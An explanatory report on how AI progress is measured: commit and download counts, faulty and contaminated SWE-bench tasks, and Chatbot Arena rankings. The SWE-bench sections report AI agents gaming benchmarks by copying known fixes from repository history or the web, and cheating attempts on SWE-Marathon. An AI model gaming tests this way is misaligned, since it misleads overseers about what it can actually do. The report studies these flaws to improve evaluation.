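Estimates of AI's effect on commits depend heavily on the method. Demirer et al. found a 36% rise from autocomplete alone, while Daniotti et al. associate the US level of AI use at the end of 2024 with only 3.6% more commits. Demirer et al. average each developer's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who commit rarely and gain most. Daniotti et al. think errors in their measure of AI use make their estimate too low.

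### Forecasting from commit counts

Tom's Hardware reports that GitHub had 1.4 billion commits in April 2026, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. A forecaster who used commits to measure output would conclude that the world's production of software had more than doubled in a month. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that commits in September were over five times as high as a year earlier, and merged pull requests were nearly four times as high.

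Demirer and colleagues' results allow a rough conversion from commits to releases. A 2.8x rise in commits went with a 1.3x rise in releases, which gives an elasticity of ln 1.3 / ln 2.8, or about 0.25. If that relationship held, a fivefold rise in commits would mean 5^0.25, or about 1.5 times as many releases. It may well not hold, since most of their data on agents comes from 2025 and newer agents can do more of the later work. But this estimate is a much better starting point than assuming that releases grow as fast as commits.

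Commit counts can also mislead when they cover different sets of repositories. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported nearly 1 billion commits for 2025, but the 2026 edition's table, reproduced in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026), gives 12.9 billion for the same year. The likely reason is that the later total covers all repositories, while the earlier report's activity figures covered public ones unless it stated otherwise, as @IT's 2025 article on that report notes.

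This difference produced at least one large false trend. In spring 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer said that the site was receiving 275 million commits a week, or about 14 billion a year. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026) described this as a roughly fourteenfold increase in one year, which is correct only relative to the 1 billion figure. Relative to the 12.9 billion figure, the increase was about 11%, although commits did surge a few months later.

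### Stars for sale

GitHub users can star a project with one click, without using it, and sellers offer stars in bulk. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) presents StarScout, a tool that looks for statistically abnormal patterns of starring. The paper estimates that even at 99% precision, StarScout would wrongly flag about 180 repositories as having bought stars, which implies that it flags roughly 18,000 in total. Proving a purchase usually requires private information, such as IP addresses.

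Many of StarScout's rules use a threshold of 50 stars, so small purchases are more likely to go undetected. These purchases also affect the studies above, which use stars to screen out unimportant projects. The tool that supplied projects for *Agentic Very Much!* requires only 10 stars, which someone could easily buy. Li and colleagues' 500-star threshold is harder to reach with bought stars, but it excludes most GitHub repositories.

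### Which open models people download

Anyone can download an open model and run it, so its developer often can't see who uses it. Hugging Face's download counts are the most obvious substitute for usage data, but they can be far higher or lower than the number of users. A test system that fetches a model every time it runs can add thousands of downloads without anybody using the model for real work. If a company copies the model once to its own server (a mirror), it may serve a million people from that single download.

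*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes accounts, such as mradermacher and Triangle104, that repackage other developers' models and post them under their own names. Downloads of these copies don't appear in the original model's count, so anyone ranking developers by downloads has to trace each copy back to its source.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download history since June 2020, with duplicates removed. In one breakdown, users with no known affiliation account for 38.7% of downloads and the United States for 27.5%, so a ranking by country leaves a large share unassigned. The top model there, with 2.9% of downloads, is adetailer, which image-generation software uses to find and touch up faces. It probably ranks so high because that software downloads it automatically.

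*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks open models by region. The cumulative downloads it counts rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026, so about five-sixths of the total came in that year. The United States, Europe and China have each had a period with more than half of downloads. China now leads, and its share of new derivatives (models adapted from an existing one) rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

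The report checks this against OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Among open models there, the Chinese share of tokens processed rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Automated downloads can't inflate token counts, but automated requests can, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Counts of derivatives and tokens have different weaknesses but moved the same way, so the shift towards Chinese open models is very likely real. The exact shares are less certain, and they don't cover closed models such as Claude and GPT.

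## SWE-bench and tests built from public repositories

Commit counts show that people use AI to write code, but they don't measure how well an AI system can program on its own. Public repositories also provide material for testing that. When someone fixes a bug, the repository keeps the old code, the fix and usually some tests for the fix. Researchers can give an AI system the old code and the original bug report, then check whether its fix passes the same tests.

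SWE-bench and its successors are the best-known benchmarks of this kind, and AI developers have routinely quoted scores on them when releasing a model. The scores have risen greatly, but programmers wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix, which anyone can look up online. Both facts distort the scores, sometimes in opposite directions.

### How a fixed bug becomes a test

GitHub calls a bug report or feature request an issue. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the repository's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with four main parts:

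- The issue text, which the model receives.
- The code as it stood before the fix, which the model also receives.
- Hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the problem.
- Hidden regression tests that pass both before and after the human fix, to catch a change that breaks something else.

The model submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It gets credit only if every test passes.

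One task comes from an issue in Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to stop the login function from querying the database when there is no username. The human fix was two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. That is easy once you know where to put the lines, but the codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It could not explore or run the code, because a search tool chose some files for it and it had to answer in one go.

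### Verified and Pro

Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the hidden test required a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each. OpenAI dropped every task in which any reviewer saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the rest, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on these. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed.

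Most of the 500 tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder successor to SWE-bench built by Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. The human-written fixes average 107 lines across four files. To reduce contamination, Scale AI took the public tasks from code under copyleft licences, which it expected AI developers to avoid in training because of the legal risk. Another 276 of the tasks come from private code it bought from startups.

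People added a list of requirements to each SWE-bench Pro task and, where necessary, the names of functions the tests expected. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The hidden tests evidently depended heavily on details that nobody could get from the problem description alone.

### Faulty tests in Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be slowing. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

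The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it rejected correct solutions. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires diagrams that take account of type hints. The human programmer happened to name a helper function get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails.

Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide: they checked things the description never mentioned. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, came from a pull request that fixed three issues in one function. The description covers only one of the issues but the tests cover all three, so models often failed even after fixing the problem they had been given.

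These figures imply a ceiling on the score. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved the other 418 and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, only about three points above the best score of 80.9%. The apparent slowdown may have had more to do with the benchmark than with the models.

This calculation assumes that all 82 tasks are impossible without leaked knowledge. OpenAI describes them less strongly, as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might sometimes guess the right function name from the surrounding code. The calculation also assumes that the 362 tasks outside the audit are fair, and that a good enough model would make no mistakes on fair tasks. The real ceiling could be higher or lower than 83.6%.

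Models were probably further from the ceiling than their raw scores suggest. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the model that scored 80.9% solved as many faulty tasks, it solved about 374 of the 418 fair ones, or 89%.

Brand and Denain found fewer faults. In 2025 they put the error rate at 5% to 10%, after examining 40 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judging 14 invalid. That would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. OpenAI looked at more tasks with more reviewers, so its count of faults is probably more accurate, but that doesn't mean all 82 tasks are impossible.

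Later scores were well above 84%. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or about 478 tasks. Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 fair tasks, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. The score alone doesn't show whether Mythos 5 remembered the fixes, whether it inferred what the tests required, or whether OpenAI was too pessimistic about the tasks.

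### Models that remember the fix

To look for contamination directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them recall it. Another model judged how much specific information they revealed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from a file it had not been shown. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another judge to check the strongest cases for leaks.

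These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but don't show how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of Verified tasks for every model tested, including cases where a model only identified the file that contained the fix. Models recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of tasks, which is much harder to explain as guessing.

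Knowing the right file is weaker evidence of memorization because a model can often guess it from the issue text. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for Verified tasks and up to 53% for repositories outside the benchmark, so only the difference between the two figures is evidence of memorization. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) made a different comparison and found a much larger gap, with models six times better at finding the edited files on Verified than on other benchmarks.

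None of these studies measures how many points memory adds to a score. A model may remember a fix it could also have worked out. However, OpenAI found that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it. Memory should help most on the faulty tasks, where it can supply the missing function name.

### Models that look the fix up

An agent can also find the answer during the test. Git, the software that stores a repository's history, keeps a record of each commit. If the people who prepare a task restore the code to an earlier version but leave the later history in place, an agent can list the commits made after the bug report and copy the fix. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the test environments for SWE-Bench Pro included the full history. An agent with internet access can get the same fix from GitHub.

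Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that when Epoch AI runs its own tests on Verified, it deletes all history after the original issue and gives the model no network access. This stops the model from looking up the fix, but not from reproducing a fix from its training data. Epoch AI also excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, leaving 484.

Lookup seems to have become more common as models improved. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes tests at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own models. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in most of its successful runs on Pro, usually from the web. When Cursor blocked access to the web and the repositories' later history, the model's score dropped by well over ten points, while the older Opus 4.6's score barely dropped. Part of the apparent progress between the two models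 therefore came from looking up fixes more often. Cursor has a commercial interest in its rivals' scores, but its own model had the largest drop, which makes the result easier to believe.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds, so a copied answer does not always mean the model was unable to solve the task. Copying the other 114 raised its score by nearly 16 points on the 731-task benchmark.

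### From 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Within a day, someone posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random Pro tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise comes from differences in how people ran the tests. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on a medium setting, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5. The table adds some intermediate scores, including one that Wombatech took from Scale AI's leaderboard in June 2026.

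| Model | Test conditions | Score on public Pro tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | Scale AI, $2 limit | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Scale AI, $2 limit | 25.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Scale AI, main results | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | Scale AI, standard leaderboard | 59.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 80.3% |

The same model scored 16 points higher in the main results than in the cost-limited runs. A fairer starting point is 43.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in the main results, which makes the rise about 37 points instead of 57. That figure still compares a score from Scale AI's setup with one from Anthropic's.

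OpenAI's audit began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some task descriptions omit requirements or are misleading, and some tests are too strict. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

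Other tests are so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The February audit of 100 tasks found weak tests to be the most common problem. It also found a task whose tests require a wrong answer, because the programmers had originally made "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of" and written the tests to match.

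### What a score of 80.3% can mean

Mythos 5's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of 731 tasks. The engineers counted 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, which leaves 482 fair ones. Mythos 5 could have passed all the broken tasks and 338 (70%) of the fair ones, or all the fair tasks and 105 of the broken ones. Its score is therefore consistent with a pass rate of anywhere from 70% to 100% on the fair tasks.

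About 69 of the 249 broken tasks mainly have weak tests, and the other 180 tend to reject correct solutions. A model that passed everything except those 180 would score 75.4%. To reach 80.3%, Mythos 5 must have passed at least 36 of them by memory, lookup or good guessing, unless the engineers were too strict in judging tasks broken.

A separate estimate gives nearly the same ceiling. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, checked solutions to 30 random Pro tasks. According to ClawdBytes' *DeepSWE crowns GPT-5.5 and finds Claude Opus exploiting a benchmark loophole* (2026), the Pro tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The expected score is then

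score = 0.76 × share solved correctly + 0.085 × share solved wrongly

Even a model that solved every task correctly would be expected to score only 76%. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve used an AI judge, so a difference of a few points either way means little.

Scale AI's repaired version, released in October 2026, provides the best evidence about which end of the 70–100% range is right. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Of the repairs, 223 changed only the grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests, so these totals don't mean that two-thirds of the benchmark was broken. When an engineer rewrote a task's description, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text.

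On the 642 remaining tasks, with no access to the web or the later history, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. The previous version, Fable 5, had scored 80.0% on the old Pro. Although Fable 5 and 5.1 aren't identical, flaws in the benchmark seem to have caused most of Fable 5's failures. However, the rewritten descriptions are clearer than real bug reports usually are, and the models could still have memorised the fixes.

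### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three repositories in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

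After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 points lower on average than scores based on tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The evidence for this was weak, and it mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

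The maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result fits Brand and Denain's low error rate better than OpenAI's higher one, although OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model often failed.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. This is one reason agents' pull requests on GitHub are merged at much higher rates. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

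Newer models still solve fewer tasks when code quality counts. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark run by the company Snorkel AI, also grades quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 46.5% of tasks on the basic measure and 29.1% once quality counted. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Fable 5 on the basic measure, at 56.8%, but behind it once quality counted, at 15.9%. The quality grades come partly from an AI judge and may differ from a maintainer's.

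### How much the scaffold matters

In the early years the scaffold, the software around the model, could matter more than the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. Brand and Denain give more recent examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a model that scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools.

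Changes to the test setup can create false trends. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It now shows only results from the new version by default, because combining the two series would show a jump that new models didn't cause. The official SWE-bench site separately compares models using the same minimal scaffold, but it also warns that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable.

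Scaffolds seem to matter less for strong models now. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds each on the repaired Pro. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for the weaker Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored near the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap, though their scores also varied little on the 51 hardest tasks. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another.

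### What the rise in scores still supports

The scores are strong evidence that the best models can now make almost any well-described change of this size to an open-source project well enough to pass the tests. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that saturation of Verified would show that models can fix small and medium problems in Python repositories on their own, and the 99% scores on the repaired Pro support a somewhat broader version of that claim. The scores are much weaker evidence that a model can decide what to build or write code that a team would want to maintain.

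Memorisation can't easily explain all of the rise, because scores have also risen sharply on SWE-bench Pro's tasks from private startup code. The best score on those tasks was 17.8% in the original paper. By June 2026, according to Wombatech, it was 47.1%. Nobody has published an audit of the tasks, and the test conditions may have changed. Even so, OpenAI went too far when it wrote that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real ability.

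The scores are poor evidence about the rate of progress. Gains on Verified slowed up to February 2026, and then scores jumped to 95.5% within about four months. Faulty tests could have produced the slowdown, and memorization could have produced some of the jump. On Pro, changing the spending limit and changing web access each moved scores by more than ten points, about as much as a new generation of models might.

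### The tests that replaced them

In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because some models had copied Pro solutions from the commit history. *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* says that people wrote its tasks from scratch for 91 repositories in five languages, so there is no public fix to copy. The Decoder reports that the switch raised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold from 65 to 76 points on the index, putting it ahead of Opus 4.8.

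Artificial Analysis soon dropped DeepSWE from the index too. The current version, described in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, averages three other benchmarks: FrontierCode-AA (132 programming tasks), Terminal-Bench (66 command-line tasks) and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (124 technical questions). On FrontierCode, a solution gets zero if it fails an essential check and 70% to 100% otherwise, so the score is no longer simply a count of passes.

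Another approach is to keep collecting new issues. *SWE-rebench* (2025) does this automatically and has gathered over 21,000 Python tasks. A model can't have memorised a fix that someone wrote after its training ended, but automatic collection can let in the kind of faulty tests that human reviewers removed from the original SWE-bench.

Benchmark makers are also writing much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents use an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks when it came out in June, so scores have plenty of room to rise. Agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts. Each task is worth five percentage points, so a difference of one or two tasks between models could easily be luck.

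## Chatbot Arena and rankings by public vote

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, unlike SWE-bench, where a model can do well by remembering or looking up an existing answer. Visitors type any question they like and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns these votes into a ranking of models. Researchers from UC Berkeley and several other universities launched it in spring 2023. Its name later changed to LMArena and is now Arena.

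The ranking measures what visitors prefer, though people often cite it as a measure of how good a model is. Preference is related to ability but isn't the same thing. Outsiders also usually can't tell how many versions of a model a developer tried on the site before one got a public score.

### From votes to points

A visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers side by side. They can continue the conversation before they vote, and may then pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. The site doesn't show which models wrote the answers until the visitor has voted.

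Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that can rank players who have not all met. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

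Software then finds the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain that the site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. To get the ratings on the leaderboard, the site multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. In points, the formula becomes

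P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The constant is arbitrary because only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so a rating of 1,400 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' ratings. In the data that Huang and colleagues studied, the site had set the constant so that an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored exactly 1,114.

Suppose model A wins 640 of its 1,000 votes against model B. The odds are 640/360, or 1.78, and the natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.575, so A leads by 0.575 × 174 = 100 points. If B wins 600 of 1,000 votes against model C, it leads C by 70 points. Even if voters have never compared A with C, the method puts A 170 points ahead and predicts that it would win 73% of the votes between them. Small leads mean very little, since a model that is 10 points ahead should win only 51.4% of the time.

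The prediction about A and C depends on some strong assumptions. A single number must describe each model's strength on every prompt and against every opponent. If C is excellent at programming and visitors start asking more programming questions, a rating based on the old votes will understate C's strength. The votes must also connect all the models, because a group that had only ever won against the rest would have no finite rating. Finally, the votes must be a fair sample of each model's results, and they aren't if developers can choose which results to publish.

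Ratings also contain random error, whose typical size (the standard error) is about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, entered the Arena leaderboard in second place. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the site called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

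The site said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the site's rules as expected. The site released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results for public review, promised to rank the downloadable version as well, and updated its rules.

The rating may have been accurate, since Arena's visitors did very much like the model Meta entered. But it was weak evidence about the model Meta released, and anyone who took second place as a sign of Meta's general progress was relying on a model tuned for Arena.

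### Private tests and unequal access to data

Soon afterwards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. Its authors combined data on 2 million battles (comparisons between two models) with leaderboard records for 243 public models from 42 developers. They had a stake in the findings, since they had access to data from Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and used Cohere's models in their experiments.

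Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. To identify the developers, the critics collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. The site discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions should not have affected the ratings. The critics found 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, all shortly before the launch of Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

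| Developer | Unreleased models found on the main leaderboard | Highest share of one day's sampled battles for a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| Cohere | 4 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Reka | 1 | 3.3% |

A model's answer about its own origin isn't always right. Several unreleased models whose answers identified them as ChatGPT belonged to the site's own researchers. The critics had only one to four answers for each of seven of Meta's 27 variants, though they had dozens for most of the others. The count of 27 is probably about right, but it covers the weeks before a major launch, and other developers may have tested just as many variants at other times.

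The last column of the table also depends on launch dates. OpenAI's 34% was for GPT-4.5 on the day after the date in the model's name and came from a sample of 100 battles.

A developer that runs its own model can keep every prompt sent to it, so appearing in more battles gives it more data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. It also estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%.

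This data is useful partly because prompts recur. Of those sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much the data could help, the critics trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time. The copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7% of the time, and the one with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy with none. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, all three copies scored between 64% and 67%.

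On Arena's scale, an increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent corresponds to about 200 points. But human voters might not have agreed with GPT-4o, and the gain would probably be smaller for a developer that already trains on many similar conversations.

The critics also found that the site hardly showed 205 of its 243 public models to voters between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although it listed only 47 as retired. They describe all 205 as silently retired, but at least nine of these must have been on the official list, because 205 and 47 add up to nine more than 243. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, a fairly small difference.

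### Two tests with Aya Vision

To find out how much a developer could gain from private testing, the critics submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a confidence interval of roughly 20 points on either side. Four other models ranked between them.

If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of the gap is about 15 points, so a gap of 17 points, or four places, between identical models is quite ordinary. The experiment shows that a difference of a few places on the leaderboard can mean very little, and that a developer who submits two entries can keep whichever scores higher by chance.

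For the other test, the critics submitted two versions of Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their intervals, of up to 29 and 23 points on either side, overlap too. But the 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error of about 17, so one version probably was better at pleasing Arena's voters.

### The site's reply

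LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of these findings:

- *Secret or preferential testing.* The site said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But some of those nine were the critics' own experiments. The site also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not been clear about this.
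- *Favouring large developers.* The site shows the best models more often so that visitors have a better experience, and large developers tend to have several of the best models. This is a reasonable explanation, but those developers still end up with more data.
- *The share of open models.* The site objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The critics count open-weight models separately, and adding their 29.7% to the 8.8% gives 38.5%. The two sides mostly disagree about definitions.
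- *The 112% gain.* The site pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark with an AI judge and no human votes. The abstract of the conference version now says that the gain was on ArenaHard.
- *The identical copies.* The site noted that their confidence intervals overlap, so the scores don't show any difference between them. The critics had not claimed that the copies differed, only that a developer could publish the higher score.

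The largest disagreement was about how many points a developer can gain by testing many variants and publishing only the best one. The critics had simulated a gain of about 100 points. LMArena simulated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expected even this gain to disappear as new votes came in.

### Lucky scores and better variants

Picking the highest of N scores is called best-of-N selection. Suppose the scores of a developer's variants follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The highest score will then exceed the mean by m(N) × σ on average, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

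To find m(N), let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw is below x. All N draws are below x with probability Φ(x)^N. The derivative of this expression gives the distribution of the maximum, and its average is

m(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. There is no simple formula for most values of N, but a computer can work them out easily. The table shows the expected gain for three values of σ.

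| Variants tested | m(N) | Gain if σ = 5 | Gain if σ = 27 | Gain if σ = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 15 points | 37 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 42 points | 100 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 points | 50 points | 121 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 61 points | 146 points |

LMArena's figure of 11 points after 50 tests corresponds to a σ of about 5, close to the random error of 6.3 points that the earlier formula gives for 3,000 votes. LMArena had simulated identical submissions, so only random error could put one ahead of the others.

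In the critics' simulation, testing 10 variants and picking the best raises the score by 100 points, which requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points. Random error would be that large only if each variant had about 30 votes, so most of the spread in the simulation must come from real differences between the variants.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation inconsistently. A summary of the results gives 100 points for 10 variants, but the detailed account gives 50 points for 20, which needs a σ of only 27. Two draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13σ on average, so the 38-point gap in the Aya Vision 32B result suggests a σ of about 34, or 31 after removing random error. One pair of models is very weak evidence, but 50 points for 20 variants looks much more realistic than 100 for 10.

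The two sides nearly agree on the gain from luck alone. The critics' appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but it uses an approximation that is too high for this many variants. Using the exact value of m(N) reduces this to about 14 points, compared with LMArena's 11.

LMArena and its critics disagree about whether choosing a better variant should count as a distortion. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the critics' simulation mixes the two effects, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder quotes the team as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

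A developer's total gain can be split into luck and real improvement. If the true strengths of its variants have standard deviation s and the random error has standard deviation e, then

total gain = m(N) × √(s² + e²)

real share of the gain = s² / (s² + e²)

With 27 variants, a true spread of 27 points and a random error of 6.3, the total gain is about 55 points. About 3 of those points come from luck and will disappear with fresh votes. The other 52 will remain, because the chosen variant is better at winning votes than the average one.

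Someone choosing a chatbot has little reason to object to those 52 points, as long as the developer releases the variant that earned them. Meta didn't release the Maverick variant that earned its score, so people who downloaded the model may have got none of the benefit.

Forecasters have more reason to worry, because a developer that tested one variant of its previous model and 27 of its new one could see its rating rise by about 50 points without any improvement in how it trains models. If it tested 27 each time, both ratings would be about equally inflated and the difference between them would still be informative. Comparisons between developers have the same problem. In one case in the critics' simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer tests privately.

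### How few votes can change the top place

Even without private testing, a model's lead can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes in Arena data, or about two in a set of 60,000, could change which model came first.

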